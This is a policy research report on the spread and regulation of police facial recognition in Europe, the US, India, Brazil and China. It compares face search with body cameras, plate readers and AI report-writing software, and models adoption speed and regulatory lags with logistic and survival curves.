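Sweden's government wanted police to use live facial recognition against gang violence and planned a law for 1 January 2026 (Biometric Update, *Sweden proposes law on live facial recognition to curb gang violence*). Parliament approved it later than planned, with a start date of 1 July 2026, 17 months after the EU ban took effect (Riksdag, *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*). The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use the technology, and the privacy authority that fined them over Clearview will supervise them (Biometric Update, *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition*).

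Italy's rules took effect on 30 September 2026, according to Zazoom's *Da oggi la Polizia può usare le telecamere IA* (2026), and the next day McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (2026) reported the start of live use. The government had sent the draft to parliament on 24 June. In late July a European Commission spokesperson pointed out that the AI Act prohibits facial recognition in public spaces. Ministers then added safeguards, including a check by a judge as well as the prosecutor and a ban on permanent biometric archives, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026). They approved the decree on 4 August, according to Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026).

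| | AI Act permits | Sweden | Italy, as approved in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims and missing people | yes | yes | yes |
| Serious imminent threats | yes | yes | yes |
| Suspects | 16 listed offences, maximum of four years or more | serious crimes with a possible sentence of four years or more | only after a crime, using cameras already installed, and only people already under suspicion |
| Who gives permission | court or independent authority | prosecutor or court, depending on the purpose | prosecutor, with some role for a judge |
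| Emergencies | start first, apply within 24 hours | the same | the same, then 24 hours for a decision |

News reports of the Swedish law mention only court permission, but the text in Svensk författningssamling (2026), the official law gazette, leaves some decisions to prosecutors. A court decides whether police may use facial recognition to investigate or prosecute a crime, and a prosecutor decides whether they may use it to prevent one or to find somebody who must serve a sentence.

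In both countries, critics can question whether a prosecutor is independent enough to give permission. Il Post notes that in other parts of Italian criminal procedure a judge gives such permission, because the prosecutor represents one side of the case. The EU's Court of Justice similarly ruled in 2021 that a prosecutor who directs an investigation cannot also authorise police access to phone records. Nobody has yet tested that reasoning against a facial recognition law.

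The Italian decree also requires police to delete images they collect without authorisation, but Il Sole 24 Ore found that the draft included an exception without defining its scope. Another article of the decree allows software on existing street cameras that can switch on face recognition after a crime. If many cities install this software, police will have live recognition available on a large number of cameras, with only legal rules to prevent its use.

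Police can also identify people in a crowd by searching recorded footage afterwards. Denmark lets its police search faces in stored footage for serious cases but excludes live use, according to Ritzau's *Danish police granted facial recognition use*. When Hungary planned to use facial recognition to identify people at Pride parades, the European Commission told Euronews that legality under the AI Act would depend on whether police ran the searches live or afterwards, as Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reports. The Act treats searches made after a short delay as live use, to prevent evasion. A search of footage from the march that evening would probably fall under the weaker rules for retrospective search, though it could still identify marchers.

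### Sixteen more months for retrospective search

The AI Act permits retrospective search but classes it as a high-risk use, which brings duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. Police who search stored footage for a suspect or convicted person must get permission from a court or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours, unless they are making a first identification of a suspect from facts linked to the crime. That exception covers a detective trying to identify a suspect from a shop camera still, so the permission rule may not apply to the most common type of search. Member states may go further and restrict or ban retrospective use, as *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide from the digital rights network EDRi, notes.

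These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act, and in May 2026 negotiators agreed to postpone the duties. They did so because the necessary standards and support measures were not ready, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The European Parliament approved the change in June and member governments gave final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirmed on 29 July that the new date was in force. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for police and biometric systems, as well as for hiring and credit-scoring software.

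The EU has therefore regulated the rare use of police facial recognition before the common one, retrospective searches. Eleven countries already ran these searches in 2021, and by the end of 2027 they will have had at least six more years without the Act's duties. Data protection law still applies in the meantime, and it was the basis for Sweden's fine and Finland's reprimand. But both cases concerned Clearview, and nobody audits ordinary searches of police photo archives as the high-risk rules would require.

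### National purchases in India, Brazil and China

In India the police mostly got facial recognition from state governments and Indian firms. Parthasarathy, Ravindran and colleagues (2024), in *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, name systems in Punjab, Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu and Delhi. According to press reports they cite, Punjab's system was in use by August 2018 and Uttar Pradesh's launched that December. The Delhi police first used the technology to trace missing children, in connection with a court case, and later extended it to general policing. The Delhi police treated a score of 80% as a match, a threshold Parthasarathy and colleagues call arbitrary, and had no rigorous safeguards against misidentification.

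In 2019 India's National Crime Records Bureau invited bids for a national facial recognition system that police in every state could search. By 2023 the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, had listed more than 120 government facial recognition projects, some for policing and others for purposes such as exams and pensions. The country's 2023 data protection act allows the central government to exempt its agencies, so the law does little to limit the police even where it applies.

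In October 2019 Brazil's justice ministry issued an order that let states spend federal public security funds on cameras with facial recognition. The state of Bahia had already begun using the technology, including at that year's Salvador carnival. By 2025 O Panóptico, a research project that tracks facial recognition in Brazilian policing, had counted more than 300 active projects. Brazil's general data protection law leaves public security to a separate statute, which Congress had not passed by the end of 2024. A fine like Sweden's was therefore unlikely in Brazil, although the nine Brazilian agencies ran about ten times as many Clearview searches as Finland's bureau.

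A national fund can give police in many states access to facial recognition at once, as federal grants to Pinellas County's sheriff did for 242 agencies. However, the recorded date will be that of a contract rather than when police first used the technology.

China's government planned the country's camera network, and local police bureaus did much of the buying. The Skynet camera programme began in 2005, and Sharp Eyes followed in 2015, extending coverage to villages. In "AI-tocracy", Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman used public procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found that local governments bought more facial recognition after political unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. These contracts can date a purchase to the month, which is more precise than most American records. They do not include the number of searches, which the Chinese police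 do not publish either.

China's personal information law, in force since November 2021, allows cameras that identify people in public places only for public security and with clear signs. Rules in force since June 2025 also require organisations that hold face data on 100,000 people or more to file with the authorities. These rules restrict businesses more than police, since "public security" covers most police work.

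### Counting countries and counting deals

Steven Feldstein's AI Global Surveillance Index, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2019, is one of two datasets usually used to support claims about the whole world. Feldstein found that at least 75 of 176 countries used AI surveillance and that 64 used facial recognition. He drew on news reports, company documents and other open sources, and did not separate lawful use from abusive use. Huawei was supplying at least 50 countries. Chinese companies often offered soft loans along with the equipment, and Feldstein named Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan as places that might not otherwise have had access. A police force may not have chosen a system that came through a loan to its country's finance ministry.

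*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) covers about 1,600 deals between 2008 and 2021 in which a firm in one country supplied facial recognition to a buyer in another, with 136 importing countries in all. China was more likely than other countries to export the technology. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import it from China, especially in years of unrest, but the researchers found no such pattern in AI imports from the US. The deals can date the arrival of a foreign product more precisely than Feldstein's yes-or-no entries can.

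Both datasets miss much of the spread described so far. Trade data leave out domestically made systems, including those that Indian firms supplied to Indian states and most of what China buys. They also leave out free trials, and so nearly all of the 88 foreign bodies in the Clearview logs. A country index that counted Clearview trials would score Finland's 120 searches the same as China's national network. Once a country is counted, the index also does not rise when more of its police forces adopt the technology.

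Feldstein also found AI surveillance in 51% of advanced democracies and only 37% of closed autocracies. Some of that gap may reflect who can afford the equipment. But a closed state has fewer reporters, no public records law and less reason to announce a purchase, so the index is more likely to miss its systems. If $A(t)$ is the true share of countries whose police use the technology and $d(t)$ is the chance that an outsider has found evidence where use exists, the recorded share and its growth rate are

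$$O(t)=A(t)\,d(t),\qquad \frac{O'(t)}{O(t)}=\frac{A'(t)}{A(t)}+\frac{d'(t)}{d(t)} .$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true share of countries using facial recognition rose from 40% to 50% over four years, while the chance of discovery rose from 25% to 72% because journalists had begun to look. The recorded share would rise from 10% to 36%, which matches Feldstein's share for facial recognition in 2019. It would more than triple while the true share grew by a quarter. Nobody has measured the chance of discovery outside the few places where logs leaked, and even there a quarter or more of first denials were false.

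Researchers also make mistakes when they copy figures from other countries. Parthasarathy and colleagues write that 42 US federal agencies had used facial recognition, but GAO surveyed 42 agencies, and only 20 of them had owned or used a system.

Counts of police searches are poorest where police bought facial recognition centrally, because India, Brazil and China, which together have more than a third of the world's population, do not publish how often their police run searches. An adoption curve weighted by population or searches would therefore depend mostly on guesses about those three countries, while one that weighted every country equally would depend mostly on how soon reporters found the first camera in each.

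## Comparison with body cameras, plate readers and AI report writing

Face search spread slowly compared with other police equipment. About a quarter of US agencies had access to it fifteen years after Pinellas County began its system. The share of local police departments that let officers carry Tasers or other stun guns rose from 7% in 2000 to 81% in 2013, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics (2015). Clearview's free trials were the exception, reaching some 1,800 public agencies in little more than two years. How face search compares with other equipment also depends on what counts as having a technology, and the best figures for testing this are those for body cameras and licence-plate readers.

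### Body cameras

In 2013, 32% of local police departments, or about 3,900 of just over 12,000, gave body cameras to at least some officers. In 2016 the Bureau of Justice Statistics ran a survey solely about body cameras, and 79% of eligible agencies replied, according to ICPSR's *Law Enforcement Management and Administrative Statistics Body-Worn Camera Supplement (LEMAS-BWCS), 2016*. From that survey, *Body-Worn Cameras in Law Enforcement Agencies, 2016* (Hyland, 2018) estimated that 47% of the 15,328 general-purpose agencies had acquired cameras. These agencies include sheriffs' offices and state police, but the share for local departments alone was almost the same.

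Agencies that were only testing cameras counted as having "acquired" them. About 45% of agencies had at least one camera in service, and 57% of those with cameras had given them to every officer they meant to equip, or 27% of all agencies. Agencies with cameras had 29 in service for every 100 officers. Large departments were the most likely to have acquired cameras (80% of those with 500 or more officers), but only about one in eight of these had finished handing them out, compared with 64% of agencies with cameras and fewer than 25 officers.

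Later surveys are less reliable. *Understanding Body-Worn Camera Diffusion in U.S. Policing* (Nix, Todak and Tregle, 2020) surveyed municipal chiefs in 2018 and found that about half of their departments used cameras, hardly more than in 2016. The Bureau's 2020 survey found cameras in 62% of local departments. *Adopting and Implementing Body-Worn Cameras* (Henry, Rojek and colleagues, 2026) found them at 91.6% of the 699 agencies that answered a 2025 survey, but only 28% of invited agencies replied. If the agencies that didn't reply had stayed at the 2020 level, the true share would be about 70%.

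Body cameras were already spreading before a police officer shot Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in August 2014. Public anger over the shooting is the usual explanation for the spread and may have sped it up, but by the Bureau's figures, about two-thirds of the local departments that had cameras in 2016 already had them before the shooting. Ballotpedia's *Police body camera use in the United States* quotes the Washington Post as writing that only a few dozen departments had camera programmes before 2014, while the Bureau's figure implies about a hundred times as many. The Bureau's survey is the better source, and a separate survey from the same period put the share of departments with cameras at about a quarter.

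Federal money cannot explain much of the early growth either. In December 2014 President Obama proposed that the federal government pay half the cost of local body camera programmes, and by September 2015 the Justice Department had given $23.2 million to 73 agencies. That number is equal to 1% of the 7,259 agencies that had cameras a year later, though larger grant programmes followed.

Police chiefs mostly gave practical reasons for buying body cameras. About 80% cited each of four reasons: officer safety, public complaints, better evidence and legal liability. The survey did not offer outside pressure as an answer, so it appears only under "other" reasons, which 15.5% of agencies chose. Nix and colleagues looked for pressure indirectly by testing which city characteristics were associated with having cameras. Southern departments of every size were more likely to have them than northeastern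 ones, which may reflect weaker police unions in the South. Among departments with 25 or more officers, cameras were somewhat more common where a larger share of residents were Black, while among smaller departments they were less common in such places. These race results were only marginally significant.

State law also contributed to the spread of body cameras. After an officer in North Charleston killed Walter Scott in 2015, South Carolina passed a law requiring every department to use them, but only if outside money paid for them.

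### Licence-plate readers

Plate readers photograph passing cars, convert each number plate to text and check it against a list of wanted vehicles. The Border Patrol first used them in the late 1990s. By 2006 every police force in England and Wales had them, according to *The Rapid Diffusion of License Plate Readers in U.S. Law Enforcement Agencies* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2016). The paper's 2014 survey is the main American source on plate readers.

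That survey covered agencies with 100 or more officers, and 76% of those sampled replied. It found that 59% had plate readers, compared with 19% in the Bureau's 2007 survey. The Bureau's 2013 figure was higher, at 63%, but the gap probably reflects the two surveys' different questions and samples rather than a fall between 2013 and 2014. The 2007 survey asked about use "on a regular basis" and the 2013 one only about use, so part of the rise since 2007 may come from the wording.

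The often-quoted figure that two-thirds of US police agencies with 100 or more officers have license plate readers is a projection. Lum and colleagues asked agencies without readers whether they planned to get them in the next year or two, and from the answers estimated a share of 66% to 73% for 2016. *The rapid diffusion of license plate readers in US law enforcement agencies* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2018) then gave "at least two-thirds" as the current level. By Hyland's counts, about 1,080 agencies were that large, so two-thirds is roughly 700 agencies, or under 5% of the country's total. Among local departments of every size, the share was 17% in 2013 and nearly 22% in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate Readers* (2026).

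| Technology | Year | Agencies covered | What was counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasers and stun guns | 2000 | local departments | officers authorised to use them | 7% | Bureau of Justice Statistics |
| Tasers and stun guns | 2013 | local departments | officers authorised to use them | 81% | Bureau of Justice Statistics |
| Body cameras | 2013 | local departments | worn by some officers | 32% | Bureau of Justice Statistics |
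| Body cameras | 2016 | 15,328 general-purpose agencies | acquired, including for tests | 47% | Hyland |
| Body cameras | 2020 | local departments | had cameras | 62% | Henry and colleagues |
| Body cameras | 2025 | 699 agencies that replied | had cameras | 92% | Henry and colleagues |
| Plate readers | 2007 | 100 or more officers | regular use | 19% | Lum and colleagues |
| Plate readers | 2013 | 100 or more officers | any use | 63% | Lum and colleagues |
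| Plate readers | 2014 | 100 or more officers | had them | 59% | Lum and colleagues |
| Plate readers | 2013 | local departments | any use | 17% | Bureau of Justice Statistics |
| Plate readers | 2020 | local departments | any use | nearly 22% | Congressional Research Service |

Federal grants drove the spread of plate readers. In October 2007 the International Association of Chiefs of Police passed a resolution promoting their purchase with federal funds, and in 2008 a Homeland Security programme spent millions of dollars on them. A reader then cost $20,000 to $25,000. Of the agencies with readers in 2014, 40% had paid for the first ones mainly with federal grants and 21% with state money. Agencies without readers mostly gave cost as the reason, and few worried about privacy. Hardly any research showed that the readers reduced crime, and many agencies could not say how many arrests had come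 from them.

Public scrutiny of plate readers came late for the big police departments. In the summer of 2012, American Civil Liberties Union branches in 38 states sent nearly 600 records requests about the readers. In July 2013, after most large agencies had already acquired them, the group published its findings from 26,000 pages of replies (Common Dreams, 2013).

Prices then fell. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2024) cites estimates of $15,000 to $20,000 for a new reader, compared with as little as $50 a camera for software that reads plates on cameras police already have. Flock Safety, which started in 2017 by selling to homeowners' associations, leases roadside cameras to police. An article by ASIS International, a security industry association, reports that Flock's customers include 7,000 of the country's more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies,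 or about 40%, while Police1, a police news site, reports 5,000. In August 2026 the company claimed contracts with over 6,000 municipalities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Flock CEO outlines policy changes after uproar over ‘surveillance’ network*. The three numbers do not form a growth curve because the last counts municipalities rather than agencies.

Flock customers can also search one another's cameras, so the cameras each one buys become part of a shared system like Pinellas County's. As with face search, audits found outsiders using a system without its owner's knowledge. According to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), the city's police found in July 2025 that other agencies had searched its plate data with the terms "ICE" and "CBP". A month later, an Illinois state audit found that Flock had broken state law by giving Customs and Border Protection access to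 Illinois data. Like Clearview, Flock is tightening its rules only after bad publicity. It will make an audit tool compulsory for police customers by 1 January 2027 and cut its standard storage period from 30 days to seven, according to Fortune (2026).

### How the ranking changes

Departments usually need budget approval to buy body cameras, which gives someone a reason to ask about rules. In 2016, 86% of agencies with body cameras had a written policy or were drafting one, compared with about 42% of the departments with face search in Oliver and Kugler's 2020 survey. The second figure comes from only 42 departments, and public controversy probably also pushed agencies to write camera policies, but the gap is large.

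The next table compares the three technologies around 2016 under four definitions. The plate-reader figures lie between the 2013 and 2020 shares. The last row uses 2020 data for everything except cameras.

| What counts as having it | Body cameras | Plate readers | Face search | Place of face search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bought or obtained its own | 47% | 17% to 22% | 52 known agencies, or 0.3% | third |
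| could use it | 47% | at least 17% to 22% | 25.6% | second |
| used it at least once | 45% | at least 17% to 22% | about 13% | third |
| used it routinely | 27% fully equipped | nearly 22% | about 2% | third |

The 0.3% is a minimum, since Garvie and colleagues asked only 106 agencies, but the true share would have to be more than fifty times larger to match plate readers. Counting departments with access moves face search up to second place, because one host could serve hundreds of departments. A plate-reader network can also serve hundreds, so counting the departments that could search somebody else's readers might put plate readers back ahead, but nobody seems to have made that count. A bill in Congress, H.R. 9716, would have the Attorney General keep a list of the surveillance technologies that state and local police use.

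Ranking the three technologies by speed gives yet another order. Body cameras gained about five percentage points a year among local departments between 2013 and 2016, and plate readers about six a year among large agencies between 2007 and 2014. Clearview gained around nine points in a little over seven months. Face search was therefore the fastest of the three if a single search counts as adoption, and the slowest if only a purchase does. Some of the difference in speed arises because one detective's search was enough to put a department in the Clearview logs, whereas a department entered the camera figures by acquiring equipment.

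### Software that drafts police reports

Axon, the company that makes Tasers, announced Draft One in April 2024 (Police Magazine, *Axon Introduces AI-Powered, Automated Police Reporting Tool*, 2024). The software transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera, and an OpenAI language model turns the transcript into the narrative part of a police report. The officer then edits and signs it. Axon promoted the product by claiming that officers spend up to 40% of their time on what amounts to data entry. By August, police in Oklahoma City were using it (Murphy and O'Brien, *Cops are using AI to write reports*, 2024).

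Axon already sold police departments body cameras and the evidence platform where they keep the recordings. Covering Companies (2025), a site run by a New York journalism school, describes how these products embedded Axon with its customers. Departments that used them could add AI report writing without installing new equipment. ICE's face-scanning app spread the same way, as a feature added to something the agency already had. AI report writing can therefore spread quickly only as far as body cameras already have, which is to more than 60% of departments.

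There seems to be no public count of agencies that use AI report writing. In January 2025 the Justice Department's COPS Office named two suppliers, Axon and Truleo, and described a growing number of users. EFF obtained records from dozens of agencies for an investigation it published that July. Rallies, an investor news feed, reports in *Axon Books $750M AI Revenue, Launches AI Era Plan* that about 20% of 65 major-city agencies adopted Axon's AI tools in the first year, which would be 13 agencies. The figure appears to come from Axon and covers all of its AI products. In September 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) still reported only a "small but growing number" of departments using it in Michigan.

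The problem of defining adoption has already recurred with AI report writing. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reported that Anchorage's police tried Draft One for three months and declined to keep it because it did not save officers time. Anchorage would appear in a count of departments that had ever used the tool, but not in a count of purchases. Axon now sells a subscription that bundles all its AI products, so a department could pay for report writing and have access to it without any officer ever using it.

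### A law within thirteen months

Utah's rules took effect on 7 May 2025, less than thirteen months after the launch. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires every police agency to have a policy on generative AI that lists which tools staff may use and for what. A report written wholly or partly with AI must carry a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they checked it for accuracy.

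California's governor signed a stricter law on 10 October 2025, in force from 1 January 2026. It requires a disclosure on every page of a report, and departments must keep the original AI draft and a record of the footage or audio behind it, Police1 reported. California was the second state to require disclosure, after Utah, as the Kiowa County Press correctly notes, though Police1 calls it the first. The law covers tools that draft a report automatically from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, according to Aleshire & Wynder's *SB 524*, a law firm's guide. If an officer types notes into an ordinary chatbot and pastes the answer into a report, Utah's law would probably apply, but California's might not.

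These rules came much earlier than those for face search. Washington's law of March 2020, the first to curb police face search broadly, came nineteen years after Pinellas County began its system, and even Oregon's narrow body-camera rule took sixteen. About a quarter of agencies already had access to face search in 2016, before either law. The rules on AI-written reports probably also came when a smaller share of agencies had adopted the technology. Judging by the small numbers in the records, probably fewer than 5% of agencies, or about 770, were using the software when Utah's law took effect, though this is a guess. The gap with Clearview is smaller. New Jersey's attorney general stopped police using Clearview about six months after its free trials took off, which is faster than Utah, but by then some 1,100 agencies, or around 6%, had probably tried it.

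Several things made it easier to regulate AI report writing early. Axon announced its product publicly and sold it to departments, whereas Clearview emailed officers directly and stayed out of the news until January 2020. Prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges read police reports and have reason to care who wrote them, while a face search may never appear in the case file. The early rules also required little of police. Utah's did not make any force give up a tool it relied on, but Washington's law on face search restricted something officers had been doing for years.

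The two laws cover about one American in eight, and enforcing them will be hard without better records. In September 2024 Politico asked seven agencies which of their reports contained AI text, and administrators had no technical way to tell, according to EFF. Axon chose not to store the first draft, so once an officer closes the browser tab, nobody can compare it with the final report or establish whether a mistake came from the officer or the software. EFF quotes a company representative who presented not storing drafts as an advantage for customers, who would have no extra copies to disclose. Under Utah's law, a department must rely on officers to add the disclaimer.

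California's requirement to keep the draft therefore conflicts with the product's original design. Only two suppliers were named in early 2025, so a state can probably change what thousands of officers use by getting two companies to change their software. No government audit of report-writing software seems to exist yet, and EFF's investigation is the closest thing to one. If California's departments comply, their audit trails should let an auditor count each AI-drafted report. American police had no comparable record of their face searches for most of the technology's history.

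## From adoption curves to a forecast of the time left for rules

Forecasting how long governments will have to regulate a new AI capability requires estimating how fast it will spread and how long a rule will take. Police face search offers dated examples of both, with oversight lags of six months to more than 25 years.

### Thirteen lags

Each lag in the table runs from the first known use to the first binding rule, or the first ruling against the police, that covered it. A plus sign marks a place that had no such rule when last checked.

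| Case | First known use | Public exposure | First audit or outside review | First binding rule or adverse ruling | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, first state law of any kind | 2001 | October 2016 | June 2016, FBI only | 2017, Oregon, body cameras only | 16 |
| Florida | 2001 | October 2016 | none known | none statewide | 25+ |
| Pennsylvania | 2012 | October 2016 | none known | none statewide | 14+ |
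| FBI's search unit | August 2011 | June 2016 | June 2016 | December 2023 | 12.3 |
| ATF, outside systems | April 2018 | June 2021 | June 2021 | December 2023 | 5.7 |
| Detroit | 2017 | 2019 | none before the rule | September 2019 | about 2 |
| New Jersey, Clearview | July 2019 | January 2020 | none | January 2020 | 0.5 |
| Sweden, Clearview | October 2019 | early 2020 | with the ruling | February 2021 | 1.3 |
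| Canada's Mounted Police, Clearview | October 2019 | February 2020 | with the ruling | June 2021 | 1.7 |
| Finland, Clearview | October 2019 | spring 2021 | with the ruling | September 2021 | up to 1.9 |
| Australia's federal police, Clearview | December 2019 | early 2020 | with the ruling | November 2021 | 2.0 |
| UK, live scanning | 2015 | by 2017 | July 2019 | 2020, Court of Appeal | about 5 |
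| Brazil | early 2019 | 2019 | none known | none by the end of 2024 | 5.8+ |

Some of these figures depend on what counts as binding. *Will Others Follow NJ's Lead In Banning Facial Recognition App?* (Karp, 2020) reported that New Jersey's attorney general told county prosecutors to stop using Clearview immediately. But his communications director said he had "asked" agencies to stop until his office understood the situation better, according to Biometric Update's *New Jersey law enforcement blocked from using facial recognition tech*. If that was only a request, the state's first binding rule was the 2023 court ruling on telling defendants, and the lag is about four years. In Britain, the lag was five years if the Court of Appeal's ruling counts, but Parliament has still passed no specific law.

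A lag has two parts, the time before the public learns of the use and the time officials then take to act. In New Jersey, the attorney general acted six days after the news broke, so nearly all of the half-year lag came before the public knew. The FBI's search unit ran for almost five years before GAO's audit, and the Justice Department took another seven and a half to issue a policy. Better reporting would have shortened New Jersey's lag a great deal but could have removed less than half of the FBI's.

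### Places that still have no rule

Florida, Pennsylvania and Brazil have no completed lag to average. The nine finished cases (leaving out the first row, which overlaps with Florida and Pennsylvania) have a mean lag of 3.6 years, but that is too short because it excludes the places that have taken longest. Counting the three as finished on the date they were last checked raises the mean to 6.4 years, which is also too low because their lags are still growing.

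Medical statisticians have the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive. Their usual remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, keeps each unfinished case in the count for as long as anyone observed it:

$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

Here $\hat S(t)$ is the estimated share of places that still have no rule $t$ years after first use, $d_i$ is the number of places that got a rule at time $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number that still had no rule just before $t_i$.

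Twelve places start without a rule. Six get one within two years, leaving 50% without one. The UK ruling at year five lowers that share to 42%, and the policy that covered ATF lowers it to 33%. Observation of Brazil ends at 5.8 years, when it still has no rule, so it drops out of the count. Only three places remain under observation when the FBI gets its policy at 12.3 years, so the share falls by a third, to 22%. Excluding the places that had no rule when observation ended would have put the final share at zero.

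The estimate assumes that places that drop out of observation are no different from those that stay. That is doubtful for Florida, which may never pass a rule. The cases also aren't independent, since five of the six quick ones concern Clearview, and journalists exposed nearly all of those at about the same time. For the other seven, the median lag by the same method is about twelve years, compared with two for the whole set. If the UK is treated as still having no rule because it lacks a statute, the share with no rule after twelve years rises from 22% to 28%.

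The table also errs in the opposite direction by omitting places that made their rule before police had the tool. Somerville, Massachusetts, banned face recognition pre-emptively, according to Governing's *How Should Government Regulate Emerging Technology?*, and the EU's ban on live recognition began before most European forces had started using it. Such places have a lag of zero or less, so leaving them out makes governments look slower than they are.

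### Fitting a curve to Clearview

For the speed of adoption, Clearview has the best dated counts. The logs give 1,803 US public agencies by late February 2020, or about 10% of some 18,000 police agencies, and the company claimed 3,100 in March 2021, or about 17%. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% becomes a straight line if each share $P$ is replaced by the logarithm of its odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. The slope of that line is the growth rate:

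$$k=\frac{\ln\frac{P_2}{1-P_2}-\ln\frac{P_1}{1-P_1}}{t_2-t_1}.$$

The log odds are $\ln(0.100/0.900)=-2.20$ for February 2020 and $\ln(0.172/0.828)=-1.57$ for March 2021. They rose by 0.63 in 13 months, so $k$ is about 0.58 a year.

If 0.1% of agencies, or 18 of them, were using Clearview at the start of 2018, the log odds were then $-6.91$. This starting share is an assumption, and probably too high, since the company was still trying other markets. The log odds rise by 4.71 in 26 months, which gives a $k$ of about 2.2 a year, almost four times the other rate. Changing the starting number changes $k$ proportionally less, to 3.2 for two agencies and 1.4 for 90.

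Going from 1% to 25% of agencies raises the log odds by $\ln 33$, or about 3.5, so it takes $3.5/k$ years.

| Points used | $k$ per year | Time from 1% to 25% | Share the curve gives for March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 (120 agencies) to February 2020 | 4.5 | 9 months | over 90% |
| start of 2018 (assumed) to February 2020 | 2.2 | 19 months | 54% |
| February 2020 to March 2021 | 0.58 | 6 years | 17%, by construction |

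A forecaster in February 2020 would have used one of the first two rows and expected a quarter of agencies to have tried Clearview before the end of that year. A forecaster a year later would have used the last row and expected 27%, or about 4,900 agencies, by March 2022. Biometric Update reported that the published total that month was still 3,100. The slow curve is also inaccurate when extended backwards, because it puts 3% of agencies on Clearview at the start of 2018, when the company had barely approached the police.

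A curve with a lower ceiling of 18% and a $k$ of about 2.5 passes through the assumed 2018 point and both later ones, and it explains why the total stopped growing. The fit proves little, because a curve with three adjustable numbers can usually pass through three points. The same curve also gives about 650 agencies in July 2019, when the company was claiming just over 120.

No single curve fits, because the adoption process changed after February 2020, when the company tightened its trials amid lawsuits and hostile publicity. The two counts also cover slightly different things. The logs include universities and other bodies that are not police. Overcounting police by the same proportion at both dates would hardly change $k$, but overcounting them only at the first date would change it more. If 1,600 of the 1,803 were police and all 3,100 were, $k$ would be 0.7.

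A forecast of the time from 1% to 25% adoption should therefore range from nine months to six years, and allow that adoption may never reach 25%. Narrowing that range requires guessing whether anyone will close the adoption channel, which can't be predicted from adoption data.

### Growth rates for AI in general

Forecasts for newer AI vary just as widely. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) sets its growth rates by comparing several sources. A logistic fit to nine years of McKinsey's survey of companies gives a $k$ of 0.25, and one to the share of AI postings on the job site Indeed gives 0.13. The research firm Gartner projects that 40% of business applications will contain AI agents by the end of 2026, up from under 5% in 2025, which the study converts to a $k$ of about 2.1. The study uses 0.85.

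| What is spreading | $k$ per year | Time from 1% to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| AI postings on Indeed, US | 0.13 | 27 years |
| any AI in companies, 2017 to 2025 | 0.25 | 14 years |
| AI agents, the study's chosen value | 0.85 | 4 years |
| AI agents inside business software, projected | 2.1 | 20 months |

The times assume that everyone eventually adopts. The 2.1 understates the projection because it is roughly the logarithm of an eightfold rise and ignores saturation; the log odds formula gives 2.5. More importantly, the rows measure different things. A company that gets an agent built into an application it already owns has access to AI, while one that hires people for AI work is closer to depending on it. Police face search has the same gap between access and routine use.

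*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) used its own scoring rubric and found that adoption among the largest US companies had more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022. If that took three or four years, $k$ is at least 0.4 to 0.5, and adoption would take at most about nine years to rise from 1% to 25%. Growth outside the technology sector was slow but accelerating, so a single rate for all firms would combine two quite different curves.

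*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) criticises the use of a single curve. According to the paper, a fixed ceiling makes forecasts too low, because each wave of new capability raises the ceiling before users have exhausted the previous wave. It instead adds three logistic curves, one each for older machine learning, generative AI and autonomous systems. Police face search fits this model fairly well. Shared state systems formed one wave, Clearview another, and phone apps built on government databases have begun a third. A curve fitted to the shared systems in 2016 could not have predicted the second wave.

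The same paper discusses the Bass model, a standard tool in marketing research:

$$\frac{dF}{dt}=(p+qF)(1-F).$$

$F$ is the share that has adopted, $p$ is the pull of advertising and other outside influence, and $q$ is the strength of imitation. When $p$ is zero, the equation reduces to the logistic curve. For Clearview, $p$ would measure the effect of the offers sent to police mailing lists, and $q$ the effect of the button that let officers invite colleagues. The distinction matters to a regulator because it can stop the advertising and the invitations separately, but three or four totals are too few to estimate both numbers. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026), which models booms and busts in the spread of technology, found only a few quantitative diffusion models made specifically for AI. One of them used data on more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

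### How much time each channel leaves

The point at which use is common enough to close the governance window is a matter of judgement. Taking 25% of agencies as the mark, and writing $p_0$ for the share that already uses the tool when the public finds out, the time left is

$$W=\frac{1}{k}\left(\ln\frac{0.25}{0.75}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right).$$

When Clearview's existence became widely known in January 2020, about 1,100 agencies had probably tried it, so $p_0$ was 6%. At the adoption rate of late 2019, the time left for rules was a little over four months. At the average rate since 2018 it was nine months, and at the slower rate of the following year it was almost three years.

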